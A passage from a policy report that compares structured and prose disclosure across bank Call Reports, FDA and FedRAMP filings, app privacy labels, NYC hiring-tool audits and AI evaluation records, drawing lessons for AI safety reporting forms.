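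The effect on disclosure is also likely to be smaller if nobody plans to examine the data. American companies had reason to expect that investors, analysts and the SEC would examine their tagged footnotes. An AI developer will expect similar scrutiny only if somebody pays skilled people to read its records.

Regulators could build a test of this into a new form by phasing it in by subject, for example by requiring structured fields for cybersecurity in the first year and for biology in the second. If every developer's cybersecurity reporting improved in the first year while its biology reporting stayed the same, the form would be a likely cause. Regulators couldn't copy the SEC's phases exactly, because there are too few frontier developers to learn much from comparing early and late adopters.

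## Regulators that replaced prose filings with structured data

American bank regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and FedRAMP (the programme that clears cloud services for government use) have each moved some of their information into a more structured form. Regulators can count things that outside researchers rarely see, such as how many filings arrive with mistakes and how many their staff can handle. Most of the figures on the results come from the agencies themselves, which wanted their projects to succeed.

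### The bank Call Report

Every quarter, American banks send their regulators a Call Report, which sets out their assets, debts, income and losses. Around 8,200 banks had to file one in 2005. In October of that year, the regulators added XBRL tags and a shared database called the Central Data Repository. The reports were already highly structured, with a set definition for each item, and banks had filed them electronically since 1998. The case therefore offers evidence about tagging figures and checking them earlier, but little about replacing prose with fields.

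Under the old process, a contractor collected the reports and passed them to the regulators. The Federal Reserve checked reports from about 1,000 banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) checked those from about 7,000. Around 30% of the time the figures didn't add up, according to a White House case study. The FDIC says it phoned, e-mailed and faxed bankers to ask them to explain or resubmit their data, which delayed publication.

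The regulators coordinate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). FFIEC's *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006) compares the old process with the first round of filings under the new one:

| Measure | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Data that met the regulators' requirements on arrival | 66% | 95% |
| Data with correct arithmetic on arrival | 70% | 100% |
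| Banks per analyst | 450 to 500 | 550 to 600 |
| Analysts' work finished, counted from the end of the quarter | 48 days | 41 days |
| Time from receiving data to making it available | several days | as little as one day |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the new system didn't let a bank send its report until the totals added up. Part of the rise from 66% to 95% may come from a change in what counted as clean. Banks previously couldn't attach a note to a figure that was unusual but correct. Under the new system they could, and a figure with an acceptable explanation met the requirements.

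The caseload figures are more informative because the new rules didn't guarantee them. If the percentages are roughly shares of reports, an analyst with 475 banks used to have about 160 problem reports to follow up each quarter. With 575 banks and a 5% problem rate, she would have about 29. Her problem reports would have fallen by more than 80%, while her caseload rose by only about a fifth. Following up errors may have been a small part of the job, or the agencies may not have had time to reassign staff after one quarter.

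The seven-day saving is also larger than it seems, because most banks had 30 days to file. Analysts had been finishing 18 days after that deadline and now finished 11 days after it. Some banks with foreign offices had 40 days, so finishing on day 41 left almost no more time to save unless the regulators moved the deadlines.

The paper is partly promotional, since it urges other organizations to adopt XBRL and one of its listed contacts works for Unisys, the company that built the database. The regulators also changed the tags, the software, the checking rules and the division of work between agencies all at once, so nobody can tell how much the tags contributed. Running both systems for a quarter would have allowed a fairer comparison, but Rosemary George of the FFIEC said in Route Fifty's *Take it to the bank* (2006) that the change "had to be a big bang" because regulators couldn't ask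 banks to report twice.

### How validation at submission works

Much of the improvement probably came from moving the data checks to the banks. The regulators wrote their rules as formulas and gave them to the companies that sell reporting software to banks. FFIEC's *Data Access, Editing, and Management* explains that a bank has to deal with every problem the rules detect before the repository accepts its data.

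Suppose a bank has $400 million in mortgages, $250 million in business loans and $100 million in other loans, but an employee swaps two digits and enters the total as $705 million. The software adds up the parts, gets $750 million and shows her an error message in plain English. She corrects the total in a minute because she has the records in front of her. Under the old process, an analyst might have found the mistake weeks later and then had to find someone at the bank who could explain it.

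Other rules work the same way. One might reject text entered in a number field, and another might flag a bank that reports credit card income but no credit card loans.

Some rules can't be so strict. If the bank's mortgages have doubled since last quarter, someone may have typed an extra digit, or the bank may have bought a competitor. The software flags the change, and the bank can correct the figure or keep it and write an explanation. The explanation goes to the regulator with the report, so the analyst has it from the start.

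A safety form could use both kinds of rule. Software could reject a record if the reported score lies outside its confidence interval, or if the developer set the threshold after the test when the form requires it beforehand. The Halyard 3 record would pass those checks, but its interval includes the threshold, so a softer rule could require the developer to explain why it still considers the model safe. The form would then require prose where a reviewer most needs it, rather than for every result.

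A bank that invents a consistent set of figures will still pass all of these rules.

### Drug reviewers who stopped writing essays

Before the FDA approves a medicine, its staff assess whether the manufacturer can make it to a consistent quality. They traditionally wrote up their findings in their own words. Joel Welch, an FDA official, criticized these "freestyle narrative assessments" in remarks reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. He said that assessors copied and pasted tables of data, and that their conclusions depended on the expertise and knowledge available to them. According to an FDA presentation, they also evaluated each application "in relative isolation", without making full use of what the agency already knew.

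The replacement is called Knowledge-aided Assessment and Structured Application, or KASA. The agency conceived it in 2016, and *FDA's new pharmaceutical quality initiative* (Yu, Raw and colleagues, 2019) sets out its design. Assessors record their findings as structured data. The system has built-in rules and algorithms for assessing risk (Mathews and Narayanaswamy, 2023, *Knowledge Aided Assessment And Structured Application (KASA)*).

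In a hypothetical case, an assessor is reviewing a generic tablet that might dissolve too slowly. If earlier reviews were in prose, she would have to know that a colleague had dealt with a similar tablet three years earlier, then find and read his review. If reviewers had instead recorded the risk and each manufacturer's safeguard in fixed fields, she could look up every similar tablet and see that hers was the only one without a particular safeguard, though she would still have to decide whether the difference mattered.

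The FDA's KASA system structures what its reviewers write. Companies don't have to change their applications, according to Citeline's *NDAs, BLAs To Start Getting KASA Quality Risk Assessments After Successful Pilot*, although the FDA plans to accept structured data from them too in the longer term.

An AI regulator could start the same way. Its staff could read each system card and enter the model version, evaluator, test conditions and threshold in an internal database, without waiting for developers to agree on a format. The staff would have to find every item themselves, but they might learn from the work, since auditors who completed a control questionnaire themselves remembered more than those who reviewed a finished one. They would also notice which facts they couldn't find.

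The FDA reviewed more than 500 generic drug applications with KASA in one year, according to Citeline's *US FDA Expands KASA Platform To Probe API Synthesis*. By October 2023, the agency was using KASA for generic medicines taken by mouth in solid form and piloting it for drug substances, Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA expands KASA review program to drug substances*.

Heavy use of the software doesn't show that reviews got better, because assessors use what their managers choose. Better evidence would be how long a review takes, how often two assessors reach the same conclusion about the same application, and how many quality problems appear after approval.

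### A format that nobody submitted

FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, is closer to AI safety disclosure because it relies on explanations. A cloud provider writes a system security plan that describes how it meets each of a long list of security requirements, called controls. An independent assessor checks the service, and government staff read the documents.

Officials have complained about such security plans for decades. FedRAMP cites a 1990 government review in which reviewers asked whether agencies' plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

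The proposed remedy was OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with FedRAMP. An OSCAL file labels each part of a security plan, so software can match a control to the provider's account of how it meets that control. That account can still be a paragraph of prose. OSCAL also has formats for the assessor's plan and results, and for the list of weaknesses the provider still has to fix.

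FedRAMP (2022) described three levels of checking for OSCAL files. The first confirms that the file is well formed, for example that every opening tag has a closing tag. The second compares it with the OSCAL schema, and the third applies FedRAMP's own rules about content. A file can pass the first two and still have a wrong or missing answer that the third would catch.

In a presentation to software developers, FedRAMP (2024) described a loop in which a company submitted its plan, reviewers found faults, and the company corrected and resubmitted it. Each pass could take months. FedRAMP was still building the software meant to catch those faults earlier.

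FedRAMP's OSCAL effort ended before it could show what software could do with structured filings. NIST released the first full version of OSCAL in 2021, and providers made the first submissions in 2022, according to the timeline in the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026). FedRAMP gave its OSCAL work a "fresh start" in 2024 and shut it down in 2025. That year FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorizations, and it reports that none of the submissions used OSCAL.

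The OSCAL Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the format, collected feedback that helps explain why. People found OSCAL technically sound but too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They valued its flexibility but complained that it made the format ambiguous.

FedRAMP blames a chicken-and-egg problem. Providers didn't produce machine-readable plans, so agencies had none to work with, and providers had little to gain from producing plans that agencies couldn't use. The banks, by contrast, already bought reporting software, its vendors could build in the new rules, and filing was compulsory.

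### Faster reviews without the new format

FedRAMP's reviews got much faster in 2025 anyway. According to FedRAMP (2025), final authorization took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, at the start of that fiscal year, but by July a typical review took under five weeks. FedRAMP had by then completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year, more than double the total for the previous year, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme.

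GSA credits its modernization effort, including a new process called FedRAMP 20x, for the improvement. But only four services had been authorized through 20x by then, so most of the improvement must have come from faster handling of ordinary applications. The starting point was also unusually bad, because the board that had approved many services had shut down for nearly a year and a large backlog had built up.

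If FedRAMP had made OSCAL compulsory at the start of 2025, the same figures would have looked like a big success for structured data. The Call Report table compares two periods in the same way, so there is good reason to be cautious about it too.

### What FedRAMP 20x changed

The 20x process, launched in March 2025, relies more on measurements of security and less on written descriptions. Providers have to meet Key Security Indicators on matters such as restricting network traffic and replacing passwords with safer ways of logging in. Instead of writing a paragraph about its network policy, as it might have under the old process, a provider can supply an automated check that reads the network settings and records whether they block the traffic they should.

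The first pilot drew 26 complete packages, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP had reviewed only 13 of them when the phase ended in September 2025, because it hadn't expected so many. A government shutdown then held up the rest. The packages ranged from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing". The providers had to submit machine-readable material but could choose their own structure, and none of the formal participants chose OSCAL.

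The second pilot attracted 14 qualifying submissions. In its review of that pilot, FedRAMP (2026) listed machine-readable files with consistent schemas among the things that significantly sped up reviews. It also listed short, clear explanations of what each piece of evidence was for, and assessor comments displayed next to the provider's checks. The review includes no timing data, so these are staff impressions, but they suggest that professional reviewers of structured evidence still want some prose beside it.

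FedRAMP also tried to move its older Rev5 process to structured data. In January 2026 it proposed to require machine-readable packages from new Rev5 applicants from the end of September, and eventually to withdraw certification from existing services that failed to convert. Most commenters had serious concerns about the complexity, and nearly all wanted more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), published in March, scaled back the proposal. FedRAMP now planned to require fully machine-readable packages only from services in the highest security class, starting in 2027. Other services would have to provide some machine-readable data but could submit most of their material as lightly structured text.

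FedRAMP published its final rules in June 2026, and they apply to everyone from 1 January 2027. The last day for new Rev5 applications is 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Existing Rev5 authorizations are due to end on 31 December 2028, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Time For A Change*.

FedRAMP now publishes its own schemas in JSON, a simple text format for data. The schemas set a minimum, and providers can add fields without failing validation. For 20x, FedRAMP (2026) requires more automated checking for higher security classes. Each indicator needs at least two automated checks in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, and four in Class D. Services in both classes also need an independent assessment.

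By early November 2026, one service, from the AI search company Perplexity, had earned a full Class C certification under 20x (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Seven services had the entry-level Class A certification, more than two dozen had pilot certifications, and nearly 100 products had started the process. It is too early to say whether agencies make better security decisions with the new records.

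AI developers could borrow the idea of recording facts directly from a system. The software that runs a safety test could write the model version, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards straight into the record. This would prevent copying mistakes and make it harder to be vague about the test conditions. People would still have to decide whether the developer had chosen a good test, which is often harder.

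### What the regulators had to supply

A published schema was only part of what each project needed:

| Project | Schema | Validation | Where the records go | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | XBRL definitions and formulas | built into banks' software | Central Data Repository | agency analysts and help desks |
| KASA | FDA's own fields and risk rules | none for companies, which file as before | FDA's internal platform | drug assessors and IT staff |
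| OSCAL at FedRAMP | NIST's format plus FedRAMP's rules | still under construction in 2024 | a process built around Word and Excel files | reviewers who mostly read documents |
| FedRAMP 20x | small JSON schemas | a checker that runs in a web browser, plus providers' own checks | providers' "trust centres", websites for sharing security documents | FedRAMP reviewers and independent assessors |

The bank regulators provided more support than the others. Banks need someone to contact when the software rejects figures they believe are right, and a year after the switch, FFIEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* still directed them to three kinds of help: a help desk for the repository, one at each software company, and agency analysts for questions about accounting and data quality.

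FedRAMP decided it couldn't afford that kind of role. Building and running tools to help providers produce machine-readable material would have taken several years and at least three to five times its budget, so it left the job to industry and non-profits such as the OSCAL Foundation. It does offer the browser checker, but warns in *How should we test JSON before submission?* that the tool "is not officially maintained and may have errors". It also had to correct some of the schemas within three weeks of releasing them, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). When a file fails, the provider may not know at first whether the error is in the file, the checker or the schema.

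Providers also have to keep two versions of the same facts, and someone has to check that they agree. FedRAMP's *Which materials must be machine-readable?* states that the JSON files are in addition to documents people can read. American companies had a similar problem with their financial statements until the SEC required them to put the data tags in the readable report.

An AI regulator would have far fewer filings over which to spread these costs. In 2005, about 8,200 banks filed Call Reports every quarter, or nearly 33,000 reports a year. If six developers each released ten models a year, the regulator would receive 60 safety records, too few to attract companies that sell filing software. Even with 200 results in each record, a short schema, a simple checking script and a few staff to return incomplete records would probably be enough. Those staff should test the records in a real review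 before the regulator makes the format compulsory, because OSCAL had a schema for years before it was much use to FedRAMP's reviewers.

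## Checks on whether structured disclosures are true

The bank regulators' software could reject a Call Report whose loan figures didn't add up, but it couldn't check whether the loans existed. A record is valid if it follows the rules of its format, and true if it matches the facts. Software can check validity from the record alone, but checking truth requires another source, such as the product itself, the raw data or something the company wrote for a different purpose.

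Researchers and public auditors have checked website privacy codes, phone apps, social media platforms, government lists of AI systems and hiring software. They rarely used random samples, so their findings show what goes wrong more reliably than how often it would go wrong elsewhere.

### Privacy codes that a browser acted on

The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, was a format for website privacy policies that software could read. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published it in 2002. Besides a full policy, a site could send browsers a compact policy, a string of short codes about its cookies (small files that websites use to recognize returning visitors). The code TEL meant the site might use visitors' information for telemarketing, and NID meant it collected nothing that could identify them.

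Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they had no compact policy or had one indicating that the site collected personal information without offering a choice. The browser could therefore block a site's cookies because the site had described its practices honestly.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. Their program checked for invalid codes, missing required codes and conflicting codes, and found at least one of these errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Some companies repeated the same mistake across many sites, and the rate falls to 24% if each distinct policy is counted only once per domain.

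Many of the errors were careless. Site owners wrote OPT when they meant OTP, or used a code that had appeared only in early drafts of the standard. Such slips would have done little harm in prose, because a person can read past a spelling mistake. But software could find the misspelled codes on thousands of sites with almost no effort.

Missing codes did more damage. P3P compact policies had codes for what a site did, and a missing code counted as a denial, so an operator who forgot to list the categories of data a site collected was in effect claiming that it collected none.

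Other sites seem to have written codes just to get past the browser. Amazon's whole policy was the invented code AMZN, and in 2009 Facebook's was HONK. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognize and didn't check for missing ones, so it accepted cookies with almost 98% of the faulty policies. Microsoft's support site recommended an incomplete policy as a workaround for a blocking problem, and Leon and colleagues found that policy on 2,756 sites.

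A stricter browser would have rejected AMZN, but it would still have accepted a policy that a blog post on the O'Reilly website recommended for the same purpose, because that policy had no formal errors. 4,360 sites used it. Leon and colleagues looked for the ordinary privacy policies of 30 of these sites. They found 15, and none matched the codes. If all 4,360 sites had copied the codes without checking them, the share of faulty policies in the full sample would rise from 34% to 47%.

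Prose disclosures would have removed the motive for this kind of miscoding, because the browser couldn't have acted on them, but users would also have lost the automatic protection. Developers would have the same motive if an online marketplace automatically refused any AI model whose safety record lacked a "below threshold" entry for biological risk. Some would make that entry whether or not it was true. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to check at least some entries against the test results.

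An outside certificate may also not cover the structured disclosure. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies had errors. Leon and colleagues concluded that TRUSTe probably didn't review the compact policies. An auditor who approves a system card might likewise not check the accompanying machine-readable record unless the contract requires it.

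### App labels and the data that apps send

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label when they release or update an app. The label resembles one that Kelley and colleagues had modeled on food nutrition labels and tested on readers, according to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). Developers choose from 32 kinds of data, such as email address and precise location, and six purposes, such as advertising. Apple states that it hasn't verified their answers.

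*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels with the apps' behavior. The study's software installed each app on an iPhone, tapped through its screens for three minutes and recorded the data it sent over the internet. If an app sent the phone's advertising identifier, for example, its label should have included "Device ID". A machine-learning model then estimated why the app collected each item.

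Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match. An app could have more than one kind of mismatch:

| Problem with the label | Apps |
|---|---|
| Left out data that the app sent | 3,281 |
| Gave purposes that conflicted with the apparent ones | 1,628 |
| Gave only some of the apparent purposes | 677 |

The figure for missing data is the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model's predictions about purposes. The overall rate doesn't apply to the whole App Store, since Xiao and colleagues selected apps that used sensitive functions or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies. They may also have missed some false labels, because a three-minute session may not trigger every transfer of data an app can make.

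Many of the developers probably didn't know that their labels were wrong. Apps often contain advertising or analytics code from other companies, and the developer has to declare what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that suppliers of such code wrote to help developers fill in the label, and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 of the apps but didn't tell developers in its guide to declare location.

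A developer who didn't know what the code was doing would have made the same mistake in a narrative disclosure. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it builds a product on a supplier's model and copies the supplier's description of the safeguards into its own record. The form could include a field for the source of each answer, so that a reviewer knows whether the company tested the safeguards or relied on the supplier's description.

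Developers also had trouble applying Apple's definitions. A phone has several identifiers, and developers can't easily tell whether "Device ID" includes the one that lets a company recognize the same phone across its own apps. In a prose disclosure, a developer could name the identifier and leave the classification to the reader. This would avoid a false entry but make apps harder to compare. A form could ask for both the category and the exact identifier.

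The label made checking easier because the researchers could test the same set of claims for every app. With four phones, they could run about 600 apps a day, so 5,102 apps would take about nine days. To compare the labels with prose privacy policies, they first needed language software to identify which of Apple's categories each policy described, and that software can make mistakes.

Some developers may also have chosen the easiest answer. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps. Among developers who added a label only because an app update required it, 50% chose "Data Not Collected", compared with 41% of those who added one voluntarily. The study didn't check whether the labels were accurate, and the two groups may have had different kinds of apps. Developers changed the labels on only 18,698 of more than a million labelled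 apps during the study.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) suggests that Apple could reduce the mismatches by scanning apps for tracking code. Even without proof that a label was false, Apple could ask a developer to explain why an app with advertising code is labeled as collecting no data, much as the bank regulators' software requires an explanation when a figure changes suddenly.

### Two accounts of the same moderation decisions

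The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to disclose their moderation in more than one form, so outsiders can compare a company's disclosures with each other even though they usually can't run its moderation system themselves.

When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database run by the European Commission. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) describes this database, which opened in September 2023, as a standardized repository of self-reported decisions. Platforms also publish totals in transparency reports. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), earlier reports typically covered six months or more and contained little information about individual decisions.

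Platforms' transparency reports sometimes conflict with their database entries. X's transparency reports indicated that it used some automation, but its database entries included no automated actions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which describes these conflicts, attributes them to the reliance on self-reporting and to the reporting tools, which let a platform comply formally while giving vague details.

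A conflict like this doesn't show which account is false, and both could be defensible if they use different definitions. Suppose software selects a post for removal and a moderator approves the choice two seconds later. The people who write the transparency report might call that automated moderation, while the engineers who fill in the database might not. Comparing the accounts also wouldn't reveal a false claim that the company made in both.

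The conflict would have been much harder to find in prose, though prose wouldn't have prevented it. The database has a field for automation, so a researcher can count the entries with a short program. With free-text explanations, she would have to infer from each one whether a person had made the decision.

The European Commission has since introduced common templates for the transparency reports, and the first reports using them are due in 2026. Shared categories should make it harder for a company to explain away a conflict between its two sets of figures as a difference in wording. But the company still supplies both sets, so an inspector needs the company's internal logs to tell which is right.

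AI developers describe the same tests in several places, including system cards, risk reports and filings with regulators. A regulator could compare the model version, score and safeguards reported in each without any special access. If these details differed, it would know which test logs to ask for first.

### Government lists of AI systems

US federal agencies must keep inventories of how they use AI, with set fields such as the stage of development and the office responsible. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the inventories for fiscal year 2022.

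Twenty US agencies listed 1,241 uses of AI in their inventories, but only five gave comprehensive information about every use, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and 13 agencies omitted required items. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

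Some of these errors would have been easy to prevent. A drop-down menu would have stopped agencies from entering stages such as "exploratory", which wasn't an option in the official guidance. A required field would have stopped them from leaving the stage blank, although a hurried official might then have guessed. Neither would have kept out the systems that turned out not to be AI, because software can check that an official has entered something but can't settle what counts as AI.

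Agencies could have left the same facts out of prose disclosures, but the fixed fields let GAO check each entry against the official guidance. GAO also interviewed officials and recommended that 15 agencies update their inventories.

A system that an agency never listed is much harder to find than an incomplete row, because nothing in the inventory shows that it is missing. An auditor would have to search contracts, software records or staff accounts. Omissions can also affect later work that uses the inventories. GAO later reviewed those of 11 agencies for a 2025 report on generative AI, and anyone who relies on an inventory alone will miss whatever the agency left out.

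New York City has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit flagged the city's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A spokesman for the city's technology office pointed out that the office's latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become better at reporting, or just that they were using more AI.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

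New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Since July 2023, these employers have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the results and contacting employers about anything missed, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The sample was mainly employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it doesn't represent the whole city.

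Even a perfect sample wouldn't have shown how many employers broke the law, because outsiders don't see how much weight an employer gives a tool's output, and that weight can determine whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. For example, if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and each of two interviews 30%, the law applies. If another employer uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and each interview 35%, the law doesn't apply.

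Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Neither a more detailed audit form nor a prose report would solve this, because an employer that considers itself exempt wouldn't complete either. The city could instead require employers to declare whether they use hiring software and, if they claim an exemption, how much weight they give the software's score. Some would answer falsely, but an inspector could check their answers against their hiring records, which she can't do if they never answer.

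Employers can also break the law by withholding an unfavourable audit. The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid such a ratio, but publishing one could help somebody sue the employer. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

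### Errors inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024. The law prescribed certain statistics but no file format, and the city kept no public collection. Some employers posted PDFs and others web pages, and some replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the documents and putting the results into one table. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

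The table made it easy to see that 54% of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the selection rate of the most-selected group. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, if an auditor rules out a very small group as the comparison, but the tool selects 60% of that group and 50% of the next most-selected group, the small group gets a ratio of 1.2.

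An auditor writing in prose might have explained her choice of comparison group, but readers would have had to read every explanation before comparing audits. A rule that rejected any ratio above 1 would have exposed the disagreement at the first filing, and the city could have clarified the definition before auditors produced another hundred results with incompatible methods. The law also leaves larger questions open. For example, it doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

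A check on the numbers would have missed other faults. An employer without enough real applicants may use test data instead, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Such an audit can contain plausible ratios in the right format without showing how the tool treats people. A structured form would help only if it required the auditor to explain how she obtained the data and someone read the explanation.

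Missing information about applicants can also make a precise ratio misleading. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and 1.21 if it selected them all.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. In the worst case, where all of these applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, but the share was still 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. They could do the calculation because the law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out. A safety record could similarly require developers to report how many test questions they excluded from a score.

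### What the city's inspectors missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city hadn't confirmed that these were violations. The Comptroller also found that the department hadn't used its formal workbook for inspectors or consulted the city's technology office, as it could have, when judging these audits.

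The choice of companies also limited what the department could find. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published audits. Reviewing these companies could reveal a bad audit, but not an employer that had failed to publish one. To find those employers, the department relied mostly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

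The department replied that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits, report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding possible violations without waiting for complaints.

An AI safety regulator has an easier task in one respect, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. It could publish a list of the developers and models that need a safety record, with the due date for each, and require developers to justify any exemption they claim. A missing record would then be visible on the day it was due, without anyone having to check whether the submitted records were true.

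## Studies of AI documentation as it is published and used

Researchers have examined test results, evaluation reports, summaries of training data and government statements to find where AI documentation leaves out information readers need, even when what it says is true. These studies measure what the documents contain. They seldom test whether reading the documents helps people judge a model better, although some of the researchers interviewed people who use them.

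### One model with two scores

Published sources give two scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. According to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the scores differ because the testers used different evaluation harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and mark its answers. Small differences between harnesses can change a score. For example, one might accept "The answer is B" while another accepts only "B".

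A reader who knows only one of the LLaMA scores has no reason to doubt it. If they then find the other, they can't tell which one to compare with another model's score unless each comes with the name of the software.

Every Eval Ever is a schema for test results, together with a public database of results that follow it. Each record describes one test run in five blocks. The invented Halyard 3 result might fill them like this:

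| Block | What it records | Halyard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a test log or from a document such as a paper | the developer, from its system card |
| Model | the model's name, and the service or software through which the tester used it | Halyard 3, pre-release version of 4 March |
| Configuration | settings such as the number of attempts | one attempt per question |
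| Results | each score, its scale and any margin of error | 61%, with an interval of 52% to 70% |
| Individual answers (optional) | the questions, the model's answers and the marks | left out, because the questions are sensitive |

The results block also records whether higher or lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 is encouraging on a test of how much toxic text a model produces, but poor on a programming test.

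Batzner and colleagues made an item a standard field only if at least one existing tool or publication already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it, and other testers could be expected to supply it. Other items go into a box for additional details or stay out of the schema. These criteria make the schema easier to adopt, but they also limit the standard fields to information that someone already reports. If no tool or publication reports how long an outside evaluator had with a model, for example, that item can't become a standard field.

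Records can be incomplete. If nobody knows what settings a tester used, the record marks them as missing instead of assuming the usual ones.

Conversion programs turn the logs of three widely used harnesses into records, so testers don't have to fill in the form by hand. Contributors have written more converters for leaderboards and other sources. FedRAMP's trouble with OSCAL suggests that such tools matter. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results that had arrived in 31 formats. It keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records, and readers can see from the accompanying information why they differ.

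### What public test results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the Every Eval Ever database to measure how well people report test results. They combined it with descriptions of benchmarks, or standard tests, which a language model drafts from papers and online repositories, and with two public catalogues of facts about models, such as their release dates. Several people worked on both projects, so *Evaluation Cards* isn't an independent check on Every Eval Ever.

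Different sources may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so software has to match the names before anyone can compare results. The software also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark refers to accuracy on one section of a version called MATH-500, in results published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

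The website then shows four signals beside the results:

| Signal | Question for the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | covers only a few settings |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry? | measures the amount of documentation, not the quality of the test |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
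| Comparability | Do scores agree across set-ups and organizations? | applies the same 5% limit to every test and ignores chance |

In June 2026, the tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the paper's abstract, 101,955 in its body). Ghosh and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, the evaluation plan and the limits on the test were always missing.

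In 180 cases, a developer and an independent party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe only what reached the database. If a paper reports the temperature but a leaderboard lists only the score, a record based on the leaderboard will leave the temperature blank. Ghosh and colleagues also note that the database does not include every public result. The 96.5% therefore better reflects what a reader can find in one place than what testers originally wrote down.

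Filling in the missing settings wouldn't solve every problem either. For ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU, the reproducibility check covers temperature and answer length but not the harness, so both LLaMA scores could have passed it. The comparability check would have flagged them because they are almost 15 points apart, but only after somebody had reported the second score.

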